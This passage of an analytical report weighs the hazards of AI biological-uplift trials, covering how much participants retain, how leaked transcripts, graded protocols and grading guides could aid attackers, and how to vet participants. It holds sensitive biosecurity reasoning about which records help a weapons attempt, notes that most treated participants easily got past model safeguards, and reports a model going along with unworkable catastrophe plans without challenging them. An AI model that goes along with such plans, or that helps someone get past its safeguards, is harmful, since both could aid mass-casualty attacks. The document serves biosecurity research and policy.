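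If those two percentages were on a common scale, r would be −17 ÷ 48, or about −0.35. The students kept none of the improvement they got from AI and learned less than they would have by working alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

A third group in the same trial used a version of the chatbot with instructions designed to protect learning. This group's practice grades were 127% higher, and it largely avoided the later loss. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that mathematics learners given hints written by ChatGPT gained significantly more than those given no help. The way a model helps therefore seems to affect learning more than whether it helps at all.

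In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the treated group worked on twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The treated group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. Part of that gap may have arisen because the study excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants in the treated group could meet that requirement by asking the assistant.

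The second experiment removed the flaw by testing everyone before the assistant became available. The treated group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. Most of the treated group, 61%, said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

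Other results are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from an AI assistant carried over to follow-up questions, with modest improvements for less educated participants and no sign of harm. The questions came right after the task and were about its content, so people may have been remembering answers.

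### From fractions to laboratory work

The hazard of a trial should be judged by comparing its treated participants with people who never took part. Bastani and colleagues instead compared assisted students with students who had practised alone, so the negative results do not show that a trial makes its treated participants harmless.

Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a harmless laboratory task, and eight weeks of unaided practice raise this to 50%. If participants who practiced with the model did 17% worse than the control arm after losing access to it, their chance would be about 42%. They would have learned less than the control arm but would still be about four times as likely to complete the task as when they arrived.

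The school experiments also differ from laboratory work in how much of the task the model can do. GPT-4 could do all the mathematics, so students could skip the practice. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the model could take over the planning and troubleshooting, but treated participants had to carry out every attempt by hand. They needed fewer attempts, so the model may have reduced their manual practice somewhat. Because it could not replace that practice, r for the manual part of the work could be well above the values that the mathematics results suggest.

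The timescales also differ, which makes the comparison even harder. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments spent about 15 minutes on the whole study, with no delay before the final test. Laboratory participants may spend 156 hours on a trial and might attempt something dangerous years later.

There is little evidence about hands-on skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres, in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. The doctors were also already trained, so the study doesn't show whether novices in an uplift trial would keep a newly learned skill.

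An average r may also be too low for the participants who matter most. Someone who joined a trial in order to learn would have a reason to ask for explanations, take in the answers and practise unaided. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the people who used the assistant in roughly this way lost almost nothing. A trial could teach a great deal to someone who intended to use the knowledge, even if the typical participant retained little.

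### Why experts may gain more

Hong and colleagues found that their novices benefited less than the models' benchmark scores had indicated. They suggest that a novice may not notice a wrong answer, whereas an expert can recognise one, ask a precise follow-up question and fit good advice into work already under way.

Experts also have the manual skill to use a better plan. Suppose a task requires both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and the chance of success is the product of the two. The figures below are invented.

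| Who does the work | Chance of a sound plan, without → with model | Chance of carrying it out | Overall chance, without → with model | Risk ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% → 50% | 5% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 5 | 2 points |
| Expert | 60% → 80% | 80% | 48% → 64% | 1.3 | 16 points |
| Novice plans, skilled staff carry it out | 10% → 50% | 80% | 8% → 40% | 5 | 32 points |

Despite the smaller ratio, the expert gains eight times as much as the novice working alone, because the novice loses most of the benefit of a better plan when carrying it out in the lab.

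Experts may also keep more of the help. If a model corrects one mistake in a plan that an expert could otherwise carry out, the correction might fit in a sentence, and the expert can remember it without practice. A novice would have to remember the whole plan and maintain a set of new manual skills. A value of r near 1 is therefore more plausible for an expert. The published laboratory trials recruited novices, so none appears to have tested this.

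*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trials by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, raises the possibility shown in the third row of the table. A novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. It argues that the barriers Hong and colleagues observed would then largely disappear. The novice would need to retain only knowledge, or access to the model that supplied it. Customer checks at such laboratories would lower the 80% figure, perhaps greatly.

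### Knowing which model helps

Even a participant who learned no biology could leave knowing which model gives useful help. Suppose three public models look equally good, but only one helps, raising an attacker's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01. An attacker who picked a model at random would have an average chance of 0.004, compared with 0.01 for a former participant who knew which model to use.

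The difference of 0.006 is larger than the 0.0045 that retained skill added in the earlier example with a tenfold risk ratio. But the difference is zero if the attacker tries all three models, or if published test scores already show which is best. Since companies publicise their models' scores, the true value is probably much closer to zero than to 0.006.

Participants' own experience may be an unreliable guide to how much the models help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with access to the models lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. Neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

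Participants could gain more from learning to use a model well than from learning which model they used. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between assisted novices and the models alone, which suggests that most novices leave much of the available help unused. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants a four-hour course in using LLMs before assigning them to arms. The course contained nothing specific to the tasks, and similar advice is easy to find online. But they suggest that future trials include stronger and more frequent training, which would bring the measured uplift closer to what a determined user could achieve. Participants could then apply that training to any later model.

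How much this matters depends on what happens to the tested model afterwards. If a halt keeps it from release, participants can't use what they know about its helpfulness, and only their retained skill and general technique still matter. If the company releases it with safeguards, former participants know that it can give useful help once they get past those safeguards, which gives a malicious one more reason to persist. The safeguards may not be much of an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of treated participants gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.

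## When transcripts, protocols and graded answers become dangerous

The earlier estimate of the records hazard treated all of a trial's records as a single file that provides half the uplift the model would. In practice, an average score gives a hostile reader very little help, while a grading guide for a dangerous task might help more than the model itself.

Such a reader may learn from a record which approach is worth trying, which of several answers works (selection), what is wrong with the answers that don't (correction), or how separate pieces of knowledge fit together into a whole plan (assembly).

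### Task texts

Researchers write the task text before any participant uses the model, so the text's hazard does not depend on how much uplift the model provides. A weapons-planning scenario describes a goal that experts thought realistic enough to test, and may divide it into stages. A reader who already knows of many possible approaches would learn from it which ones specialists take seriously.

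The text of a task can also narrow a search. Hong and colleagues left participants to find their own methods, but for the DNA task they supplied 17 pieces of DNA, and each target could be made from two of them. Seventeen pieces give 136 possible pairs. A real project starts without such a list, and deciding what belongs on it takes expertise.

Standards for success are informative too, because a person working alone often doesn't know whether a result is good enough to build on. Textbooks and suppliers publish similar standards for harmless tasks, so revealing those matters little, but the standards for a dangerous task could spare someone months of uncertainty.

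### Transcripts, notebooks and protocols

Transcripts are the largest record. In Hong and colleagues' study, treated participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. These 77 people attended about 37 sessions each, so they sent roughly 65,000 prompts in total.

If the model had no safeguards, a leaked transcript gives outsiders answers that the public version would refuse to give. The questions are also useful because they show where people get stuck. As Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out, a textbook alone cannot teach someone why a delicate virology experiment failed or how to fix the next one. A transcript in which a model solves that problem correctly records this kind of knowledge.

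Deleting the transcripts would not remove all of the model's output if participants had copied its text into their answers, as they often did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

A participant's notebook or written protocol is shorter and better organised. Its author has usually discarded some false starts and put the remaining steps in order, which saves a reader much of that work. A laboratory notebook may also show which attempts worked. Hong and colleagues' participants could send their assembled DNA for sequencing every day and had the results within 24 hours, and a notebook that includes such results is already partly graded.

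Hong and colleagues limited what anyone could assemble from their trial by choosing tasks with no chemical or biological connection to one another. Someone who collected the notebooks from every task would still not have instructions for a single project.

### The errors in the Active Site records

When a model gives little uplift, its transcripts may contain many mistakes. Joe Torres, one of Hong's co-authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

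*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) gives the fullest account of these mistakes. It compares the trial's transcripts with the participants' notebooks. It focuses on choosing the right pieces and the right method for joining them, a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill.

The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 treated participants who requested materials for this task used the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempts, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose design could have worked, 12 succeeded, or 41%. In the original results, manual work had seemed to account for 44 failures, because 56 participants had requested the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed. But many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct.

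A thief who took one of these 60 notebooks at random would have had about an even chance of copying a design that could not work. With all 60, the thief might have done better. If the workable designs agreed while the wrong ones differed from one another, the thief could have picked out the right design without the grades, because it would have been the most common.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. If a better model had led all 60 people to the right design, and 41% had still managed the manual work, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But even if nobody's manual skill had changed, the notebooks would have become more useful to a thief, because each would have contained a workable design.

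In the same figures, participants who requested materials and had access to the model succeeded 20% of the time. Someone with the right design and the same manual skill might succeed up to 41% of the time. A leaked answer could therefore help a novice more than access to the model that produced it.

This changes the earlier estimate of the records hazard, in which an attacker with the model had a 0.01 chance of success and the records added 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ expected successful attacks. If a leaked answer doubled the attacker's chance to 0.02, the records would add 0.01 × 10 × 0.019 = 1.9 × 10⁻³, about four times as many. One step of a harmless task is weak evidence for that doubling, but it shows that the assumed share of one half may be too low for graded records.

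### Why grading adds hazard

Novices have trouble telling a working answer from a plausible wrong one, and models seem to give them little help with this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 12% of assisted novices rated error detection as the model's most useful contribution. Expert graders supply the missing judgement, so a reader who has their grades can discard the failed answers without understanding why they failed.

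Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview show how detailed such grading can be. According to the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Experts had prepared a 96-point grading guide that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants who used a version of the model without safeguards averaged 4.3 of these.

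A simple model shows how much a reader gains from grades like these. Suppose that every protocol has the same chance of failing at each of the 18 points, and that failures are independent. With an average of 4.3 failures, the chance of passing any one point is about 76%, and the chance of passing all 18 is 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. The table gives the chance that someone who steals 12 protocols ends up with one that has no critical failures. A thief without grades has to pick one at random, while a thief with grades needs only one of the 12 to be sound.

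| Average critical failures | Source of the average | Chance without grades | Chance with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 4.3 | Participants using Claude Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1.8 | The level below which Anthropic considers the result notable | 15% | 86% |
| 0.5 | Invented, for a much better model | 60% | Over 99.9% |

The grades raise the thief's chance of finding a sound protocol by about 8 percentage points when protocols average 4.3 failures, by 71 points when they average 1.8, and by 40 points when they average 0.5. Grading adds most when the model produces a mixture of sound and unsound protocols. It adds less when the model is weak, because there is usually no sound protocol to find, or when the model is very good, because almost any protocol would work. A halt threshold could easily fall between these extremes, where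 researchers would most want careful grading.

The table also suggests that the hazard from the records can rise faster than in the first calculation, which assumed that a reader's gain from them grows in proportion to the model's help. Between the first two rows, the average number of failures falls by about a third, but the chance that a randomly chosen protocol is sound rises about 27-fold. This is because modest improvements at each of the 18 points multiply, as they did in the earlier seven-step example.

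Some points are probably hard for everybody. If failures were independent, about four of the 12 people using Mythos Preview should have had three or fewer critical failures. Only two did, and even the best protocol had two. This weakly suggests that participants tended to fail at the same points. If all 12 protocols fail at the same two points, sorting through them won't produce a sound one.

Point-by-point grades are also less dangerous when participants fail at the same points. If participants failed at different points, a reader with these grades might combine the sound parts of several protocols, although parts written by different people may not fit together. A reader could not do this with a published average or with the totals in the system card, which show how good the protocols were but not which parts to trust.

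### Grading guides and graders' comments

A grading guide can be dangerous even if every participant failed, because the people who wrote it had to know the right answers. Its quality depends on their expertise, not on the model, so a guide that lists the acceptable answers is equally informative whether the risk ratio is 1 or 10. It also exists even if the trial never takes place. A trial with low uplift can therefore still leave behind a dangerous guide, unless its writers are careful about what they include.

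The wording of a grading guide greatly affects how much it reveals. An instruction to award a point if the plan "uses a suitable method" reveals little, because the grader has to know which methods are suitable, whereas a list of those methods discloses them to anyone who reads the guide. The vaguer guide is safer, but it needs graders with more expertise, and two of them may disagree about the same plan.

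A detailed guide would also make public models more useful to an attacker, who could check the models' answers against it. Candidate answers are already easy to get. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols that biologists wrote with the model's help. Replacing human trials with automated tests would therefore remove the hazard from participants but leave much of the hazard from records.

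Graders' comments can reveal nearly as much as the guide. In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. The expert graders found technical gaps even in the best plans, and noticed that the model had sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. From such comments, a hostile reader would learn which gaps to fix and which ideas to drop.

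### Error analyses, scores and headline results

An error analysis explains why participants failed, so it consists almost entirely of corrections. Rodriguez and colleagues' article identifies the correct pieces of DNA and the correct method in a single sentence. Publishing that answer does no damage because the task is harmless. A similar sentence about a dangerous task could be the most valuable one in the trial's records, and short enough to remember.

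However, error analyses are hard to do without. Before this one, a reader of the trial's results could have concluded that manual skill would protect the public from much better models. The analysis weakens that conclusion, which matters to anyone setting a halt threshold. It also depended on linking different records. Requests for materials suggested that 56 people had made the right choice, and only the notebooks showed the true number. Keeping the records in separate files would have made them less useful to both thieves and researchers.

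Scores carry much less information than the work they describe. One of Anthropic's automated tests measures whether a model can design DNA that gene-synthesis companies would fail to recognise as dangerous. Mythos Preview could not reliably produce designs that both escaped screening and assembled correctly. That finding would help an attacker little. The designs could have helped considerably if any had worked, and a list of which came closest would be even more dangerous.

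Scores are more informative when researchers average them for each stage of a plan, because readers can then see where to rely on the model and where to look for a human expert. An average across the whole plan shows only that the model helps.

The headline result is usually the least dangerous record. In the system card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic says that the unsafeguarded version "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A hostile group could conclude that the model is worth stealing or its safeguards worth attacking, but it would learn nothing about how to make a weapon. A result that shows no uplift might even discourage an attempt.

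A halt rule would make a trial's main result almost impossible to conceal. If training stopped only when measured uplift exceeded the threshold, anyone who saw it stop would know the trial had found that much uplift. They could be less sure if the rule also stopped training for other reasons, such as an unclear result.

### Written plans since 2023

RAND ran one of the first written-plan trials in 2023, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results the following year as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Plans written with LLMs did not differ significantly in quality from those written with only the internet. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals may have reduced the help they got. Someone who stole the LLM-assisted plans would probably have gained little that was not in the other plans.

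The results had changed by 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans written with the Claude 4 models much higher and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

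In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Everyone had 16 hours of working time. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one.

Progress between models was uneven. Participants using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups over only three, so the difference may reflect the conditions rather than the models. It may also be due to chance, because the groups were so small.

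The trial in which ten biologists planned a catastrophe had a similar outcome. The graders judged that no plan both received high uplift from the model and was likely to succeed, and they considered the results consistent with those for earlier models.

These trials used different tasks and participants, so their scores can't be read as a single trend. They suggest that plans made with AI help have gone from no better than those made with the internet alone to clearly better, though they still contain errors that would make them fail. If so, the records of these trials have not yet reached their most dangerous stage.

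Other tests may already have reached that point. In a red-teaming exercise with no control arm, Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to try to develop a plan for a mass-casualty attack using Mythos Preview. The median specialist rated the model's help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Yet most produced a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps would have taken substantial outside expertise.

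With moderate uplift, the specialists produced more dangerous records than novices might produce with larger uplift from the same model, because the specialists supplied so much of the knowledge themselves. The danger of a leaked plan depends on its quality, regardless of who contributed the knowledge. Uplift is therefore a poor guide to how carefully researchers need to protect a particular file, especially one written by experts.

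### How much is already public

Some of what these records contain is already public. Hindustan Times reports that advances in genetic sequencing have made recipes for biological agents widely available. Anthropic notes that the procedure in its virology trial is known and published, so a leaked protocol would not have revealed a new method.

But that trial is also a good test of the reply. The six people in the internet-only group had PhDs in biology and 16 hours to work on a published procedure, and they still could not write a complete protocol for it. A likely reason, according to Anthropic's 2025 article, is that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. Access to the right source is of limited use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones.

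Public sources are most useful for finding possible approaches and individual facts. They are less useful for choosing among published methods, because readers have to judge which ones to trust, and even less useful for correcting mistakes, because scientists rarely publish full accounts of their failed attempts. Putting the pieces together also takes skill as well as information. A graded protocol from a successful trial could provide methods and facts already selected, corrected and assembled, even if every fact in it had been published before.

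The reply is stronger when the comparison is with public AI models instead of published papers. Anyone who wants the answer to Active Site's DNA task can now ask a 2026 model, so an error analysis of the 2025 trial loses most of its value as a source of corrections once better models are public. Grades and grading guides lose their value more slowly, because a reader who can get many good answers from a public model may still not know which to believe. They become redundant only when public models can also check answers reliably, and a halt could delay that.

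Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to carry it out. Anthropic stresses that the procedure in its virology trial is difficult even for experts, but it is uncertain how far this difficulty protects the public from novices. In a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, although the protocols were basic. Among Active Site participants with a workable design, 41% succeeded, which is a higher rate than the original results suggested, but the researchers had simplified the task.

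## Vetting participants and graders

In the hazard formula, vetting mainly lowers q, the chance that a participant later attempts an attack. It doesn't change how much the model helps participants or how much of that help they retain.

Vetting also lowers L, the chance that records leak, but only by reducing deliberate leaks by people with access. As an invented example, suppose these leaks account for 0.3 percentage points of the earlier 1% leak probability, and outside thieves and honest mistakes account for the other 0.7. If vetting kept out 80% of deliberate leakers, L would fall only from 1% to 0.76%.

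In the earlier example with a tenfold risk ratio, the records were about 130 times as hazardous as the participants, so eliminating the participant hazard would reduce the trial's total hazard by less than 1%. But if the recruitment advertisement attracted people with a q of 1 in 1,000, participants would account for about 43% of the total, and vetting them would matter much more.

Graders need vetting too, because they see everyone's answers and know which ones are right. A specialist who could have written the grading guide learns little from it, so the main worry is that they might copy or lose the collected answers. Strict vetting of graders barely weakens the evidence, because graders, unlike participants, don't need to resemble an attacker.

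### How good a screen has to be

If a screen excludes a share s of would-be attackers, the participant hazard falls to 1 − s times its previous level. To offset a k-fold rise in hazard, s must therefore be at least 1 − 1/k.

| Rise in participant hazard | Share of would-be attackers the screen must exclude |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | 80% |
| Tenfold | 90% |
| 22-fold (risk ratio rises from 1.4 to 10) | About 96% |
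| Thirtyfold (gain rises from 5 to 15 points, with enough people for a clear answer) | About 97% |

If screening excluded 80% of would-be attackers, a trial with a risk ratio of 10 would still be about 4.5 times as hazardous as an unscreened trial with a ratio of 1.4. The table assumes the earlier trial had no screening. If that trial had already excluded 80% of would-be attackers, the later trial would have to exclude about 99% to be equally safe.

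Researchers could combine two screens, such as a records check and an interview. If each caught 80% of malicious applicants and their errors were independent, together they would catch 96%. The errors would probably overlap, because a malicious applicant with a clean record and a plausible manner might pass both. If the second screen caught only half of those the first missed, the two would catch 90%, enough to offset a tenfold rise in risk.

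Vetting can also raise the hazard if it leads researchers to recruit specialists. In the earlier invented example, an expert gained eight times as much from the model as a novice working alone. If experts and novices were equally likely to attempt an attack, replacing novices with screened experts would lower the hazard only if the screen excluded more than 87.5% of would-be attackers.

### Why rare intent makes a screen hard to test

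Doctors can test a medical screen on patients known to have the disease, but no comparable group of would-be biological attackers exists. To show with 95% confidence that a screen catches at least 96% of such attackers, researchers would need to see it catch 74 out of 74. If q is 1 in 100,000, they would have to follow about 7.4 million people to find that many. They would also have to admit everyone regardless of the screen's result, because an excluded person's later behaviour doesn't show what they would have done with the model's help.

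False alarms are easier to count, and they would make up nearly all of the exclusions. Suppose 100,000 people apply, one of them a would-be attacker, and a screen catches 96% of attackers but wrongly excludes 2% of everyone else. It would exclude about 2,000 harmless people and, most likely, the attacker, and the researchers would have no way of telling which of those people was the attacker.

### What trials have done

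Hong and colleagues advertised the Active Site laboratory trial at local universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Participants had to be at least 18, available for the whole trial, and able to follow written instructions in English. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. The trial excluded anyone who could not complete safety training, refused random assignment, or refused to follow the rules. The published criteria do not include a background check.

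Open recruitment is easier to defend when the tasks are harmless, as these were. But participants in the treated arm had eight weeks of access to models without safety classifiers and could have asked them about things other than the tasks. Software recorded how participants used the models and the internet. Hong and colleagues describe this as data collection, though it could also have revealed dangerous questions if someone was checking for them.

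Vetting was stricter in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All 100 were US citizens or permanent residents and passed a criminal background check. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement and received training on confidentiality and the harmful uses of research.

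Half of each group had access to GPT-4. The students used the standard version, while the experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI says it limited the research-only version to the experts because it was sensitive and staff watched the experts in person at a secure site. It adds that the experts had less experience with language models than the students, and with a model that didn't refuse, they didn't have to learn ways around its safeguards. Both groups had passed the same background check, so the experts' extra security came from supervision.

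Giving experts and students different models for security reasons made it harder to isolate the effect of expertise. On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, or because their model didn't refuse. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

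OpenAI kept the study small, partly because each repetition exposes a new group of people to dangerous information, and other developers' trials expose more. OpenAI reports the graders' qualifications but doesn't describe how they were vetted. The first grader had a PhD in virology and over a decade of professional experience.

Vetting in more recent trials is difficult to compare. The Los Alamos trial recruited the laboratory's own employees, whom their employer had probably already checked to some extent. Paskov and colleagues interviewed the people who ran 16 studies, seven of which concerned worst-case misuse in some way. Most recruitment was through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. One complained that companies' reports on their models often leave it unclear whether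 participants had a day or a week for the task, so these reports may leave out vetting too.

### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the aim as keeping these materials from "individuals who might intend to misuse them". An applicant submits fingerprints and a form, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism, military and mental health records, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024).

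The law bars several groups listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, including people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the US unlawfully and members of terrorist organisations. Approval lasts up to three years, and the government can cancel it sooner. The FBI receives an automatic alert if an approved person is arrested. In July 2024 it was monitoring 10,736 people this way.

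Since the checks began, the FBI has completed 88,536 of them and restricted 500 people, or about one for every 177 checks. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 18 people were restricted in 2024, seven of them for being in the US unlawfully, the most common reason. The checks do find disqualifying records, but these figures don't measure how many of those people would have misused a pathogen.

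The program also reports no illnesses or deaths among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. That record is reassuring about laboratory safety, but it is weak evidence about how well screening works. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. Even without screening, if their q were 1 in 100,000, the expected number of would-be attackers among them would be about 0.09, and the chance that there were none would be above 90%.

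A weapons uplift trial could easily fall outside the Federal Select Agent Program's rules, which define access as having a pathogen or toxin, or being able to get hold of one. Someone who only used an unsafeguarded model to write a plan, or only graded such a plan, would not have access under that definition, however dangerous the plan was.

Extending the same checks to novices would also work poorly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, most of whom would have had only a few years of adult records to search. The FBI says marijuana use in the past year can bar an applicant, even in a state where it is legal. Such a rule might exclude many students for behavior that has little to do with planning an attack.

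### Clearances and the 2001 anthrax letters

Security clearances involve a deeper investigation than the pathogen checks. In *The Uncleared Lab*, the blogger aghuff compares those checks with US clearances for nuclear weapons work, which cover financial history and foreign contacts and require holders to be evaluated throughout their careers. The blogger argues for a similar system for a small set of biological research whose misuse would be catastrophic.

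Its main example is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges. A later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence did not definitively establish that the anthrax came from his flask. aghuff doesn't believe Ivins was involved.

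The uncertainty about Ivins's guilt weakens the lesson about insiders, though the post claims it sharpens it. His case shows that vetting failed to stop a trusted insider only if the FBI was right that he sent the letters. Either way, the letters came before the Federal Select Agent Program, so they don't test its current checks.

Whoever sent the letters, a one-time check can find only what exists when it takes place, and a person may form the intention to attack years later. Suppose half of the participants who eventually attempted an attack formed the intention after the trial. Even a perfect check at entry would exclude only the other half, which would offset a twofold rise in hazard. To offset a 22-fold rise, even with a perfect check, all but about 4% of eventual attackers would have to have formed the intention before entry.

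Continuous evaluation is meant to close this gap, but it suits a laboratory better than a trial. A pathogen laboratory that loses confidence in someone can take back their keys and change the locks. Trial organizers can cut off a participant's access to the model and the records, but the participant keeps what they have learned, so monitoring after the trial can provide a warning but can't take that knowledge back.

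### What vetting costs the evidence

Researchers can't recruit real attackers for a trial, so they use students, professionals or specialists. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants' motives and incentives differ systematically from an adversary's. Vetting deliberately widens this difference. A paid volunteer with a clean record might give up after weeks of failure when a person determined to build a weapon might persist, so a vetted trial could understate how much the model would help an attacker.

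Vetting can also change the result by changing the participants' level of skill. Suppose the halt threshold is a risk ratio of 2 for novices, and the true ratios are 5 for novices and 1.3 for experts, as in the earlier invented example. If the researchers could clear only experts, training would continue, although a trial with novices would have stopped it. If the threshold were instead a gain of 10 percentage points for novices, a trial with experts would wrongly stop training, because the expert in the example gained 16 points and the novice only 2.

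OpenAI had trouble recruiting a representative group even of students. Its student participants had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than it had expected, and it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. OpenAI attributes the unrepresentative sample to how it found participants and doesn't mention the vetting, but requiring US residency and a background check would narrow the pool further.

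Finding enough vetted people would also be difficult. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs 2,656 people to give a clear answer about a model 5 points below the threshold. That is about 30% of the number of people approved to work with dangerous pathogens in the US at the end of 2024. Few of those approved would be novices, and most would have other work to do. A research team could vet new people instead, but this would take time, and developers might release new models in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial.

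Researchers could estimate how much vetting distorts the result by giving vetted and unvetted people the same harmless task with the same model. If the unvetted group's risk ratio were twice as high, they could adjust upward the result of a sensitive task that only vetted people had attempted. The adjustment would depend on a guess about how far the difference carries over to dangerous work, but it would be better than treating the vetted group as typical.

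### What participants give up

Vetting protects people outside the trial but burdens participants. Background checks expose private information, confidentiality agreements limit what participants may say about weeks of their lives, and monitoring may continue long after the payments stop. Each measure needs to be justified by the danger of the particular trial. A trial in which volunteers grow harmless cells with help from a model whose safeguards are on would hardly justify any of them.

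Participants need to know about these burdens before they consent. Hong and colleagues told their participants they could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for time already spent. In a trial that gives participants dangerous help, those who withdrew would still know what they had learned, so the consent form would have to list the duties that continued after withdrawal.

OpenAI told its participants not to discuss the study's content, post it online or save any of it, even if it came from public sources. These rules probably prevent careless disclosure better than deliberate misuse, since a person willing to attack strangers is unlikely to worry about breaking a contract. Confidentiality rules should also leave participants free to report a safety problem or speak to a lawyer.

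Excluded applicants need some protection too, because nearly all of them will be harmless. For its proposed system, aghuff's post recommends letting people see and respond to the information against them. The Federal Select Agent Program gives people 180 days to appeal, but they remain barred during the appeal. An eight-week trial could end before an appeal was decided. A lasting record that someone had judged them unfit to learn about biology might matter more to applicants than losing their place, so research teams should keep the reasons for an exclusion private and delete them when they can.

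Whether to monitor participants afterwards depends heavily on how many people an attack would kill. The illustrative trial with a tenfold risk ratio adds one expected successful attack for every 300,000 or so trials, or about 22 million treated participants. Monitoring that stopped every one of these attacks would prevent one expected death for every 22 participants monitored if each attack would have killed a million people, but would require monitoring more than four million participants to prevent one expected death if each would have killed five.

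Monitoring should at least end at some point, such as when a public model that offers the same help is released. If a halt prevents that release, the reason for monitoring could last as long as the halt.

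## Containing the tasks, the site and the records

Containment limits how much dangerous knowledge a trial produces and how far it can spread, whereas vetting is meant to keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. Replacing a dangerous task with a harmless one reduces what participants and thieves can gain, and handling the records carefully lowers L, the chance that they leak.

### Legal limits on testing

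The law rules out the most realistic trials. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans member states from developing biological weapons or producing biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and tightly limits who may make the most dangerous chemicals, how much they may make and for what purposes. Member states must enforce these bans at home, so national laws also make such work a crime for individuals and companies.

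Both treaties allow protective research, but a team running an uplift trial would struggle to explain why protection required dozens of novices to produce a dangerous agent. Laboratory trials therefore need proxy tasks.

Nobody makes anything in written-plan trials, so the main constraint is the information hazard. A plan that is legal to write can still be dangerous if it leaks. Researchers can use proxies here too, by asking for a plan to produce something harmless.

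### The Active Site safeguards

Hong and colleagues used harmless materials in every task of the Active Site trial. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, used a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria in the DNA task, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. The RNA they measured was unrelated to that virus, which was one way the trial kept its tasks unconnected.

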